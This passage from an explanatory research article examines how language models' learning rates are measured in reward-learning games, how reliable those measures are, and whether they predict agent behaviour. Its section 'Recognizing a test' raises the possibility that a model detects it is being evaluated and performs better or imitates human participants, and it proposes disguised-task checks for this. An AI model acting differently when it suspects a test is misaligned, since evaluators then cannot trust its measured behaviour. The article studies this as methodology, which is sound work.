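For Gemini and GPT-5.2, the two schedules give almost identical rates, which is encouraging, especially since Wang and colleagues fitted them to separate sets of runs. DeepSeek's rate for gains falls by two-thirds under one equation and rises slightly under the other. Gemini's rates also depend on the equation. The rates are fairly stable descriptions of play under a given equation, but they are not fixed traits of the models. Wang and colleagues also warn against reading them as "literal psychological constants".

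The checks varied the letters and the order of the options, but not the story. Other experiments give mixed evidence on whether changing the story would matter. GPT-4o played 19 versions of the Iowa gambling task in much the same way, whereas rewording the horizon task changed how GPT-3 explored. Human measurements can also be unreliable. In the reversal game, people's learning rates for gains showed almost no correlation between two sessions five weeks apart. Such a measure is poor at ranking individuals, though a group average can still be stable.

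Results can also go out of date when a company replaces a model. Wang and colleagues used DeepSeek through a service called "deepseek-chat". That name does not specify a version, so anyone who repeats the experiment with it may be testing a different model.

Newer models may also be less like people. Binz and colleagues (2026) compared base models, which have learned only to predict text, with versions trained further to follow instructions or to reason. They tested how well the models predicted the choices of about 208,000 people in hundreds of experiments. The further training made the predictions slightly worse, by an average of 0.11 standard deviations for instruction training and 0.14 for reasoning training. Among Alibaba's Qwen models, the decline from instruction training grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

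These effects are small, and they concern predicting human choices rather than a model's own play. But most studies of learning rates use chatbots that have had this further training. If such a chatbot differs from people, the training that made it an assistant may be the cause, and the base model may show no such difference. Researchers can test both versions where developers publish them.

### Recognizing a test

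A prompt that specifies 250 trials, describes two planets and allows only a one-letter answer is unlike most requests from ordinary users. A model that recognizes it as a test might perform better than usual, or imitate a human participant. In Bose's experiments, naming a classic experiment in the prompt changed some models' answers, which gives some reason for concern.

People also know when they are in an experiment, and some try to do what they think the researcher wants. But few of them have read the literature on optimism bias, much of which may be in a language model's training data.

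To check whether a model's learning rates depend on its recognizing the test, researchers could copy the prompt at the end of each run and ask the model what the text is for and what result the researcher expects. They could then compare the learning rates of runs where it answered correctly with those where it did not. However, a model might recognize a test without saying so, or might suspect one only because it was asked. A stronger check would present the same payoffs as a log of deliveries by two suppliers, within an ordinary office task. If the learning rates stayed the same, recognition of the test would be unlikely to explain them.

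### From slot machines to agent work

The practical reason to measure a model's learning rate is to predict what the model will do when a tool stops working or a plan fails. Psychologists would ask whether the test is valid, meaning whether it measures what it is meant to measure and whether its results carry over to other situations. Wang and colleagues argue that such tests belong in benchmarks because a good total score can hide rigid behavior, as Gemini's did on the random schedule.

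Results from the planet game loosely match those from Ye's test, in which agents choose between groups of software tools. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the slowest of the three models to leave a planet that had stopped giving rewards, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro tended more than GPT-5.5 to commit to one group of tools. But the two tests used different versions of the models, and even a useless measure would put two model families in the right order half the time by chance.

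A proper test would give the same models both kinds of task. If the true correlation between a model's learning rate for losses and its persistence with failed tools were 0.5, researchers would need about 29 models for an 80% chance of detecting it. CogBench tested 35, so that many is feasible, though closely related models provide less information than independent ones. Researchers would also have to check that the learning rate predicts persistence better than general ability does, since a more capable model may do better at both tasks.

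Even a good correlation might hold only for agents with similar instructions. In Ye's test, a sentence or two of instruction changed how GPT-5.5 chose its tools. Companies write long instructions for their agents, so researchers who want to predict an agent's behavior should measure its learning rate with those instructions in the prompt.
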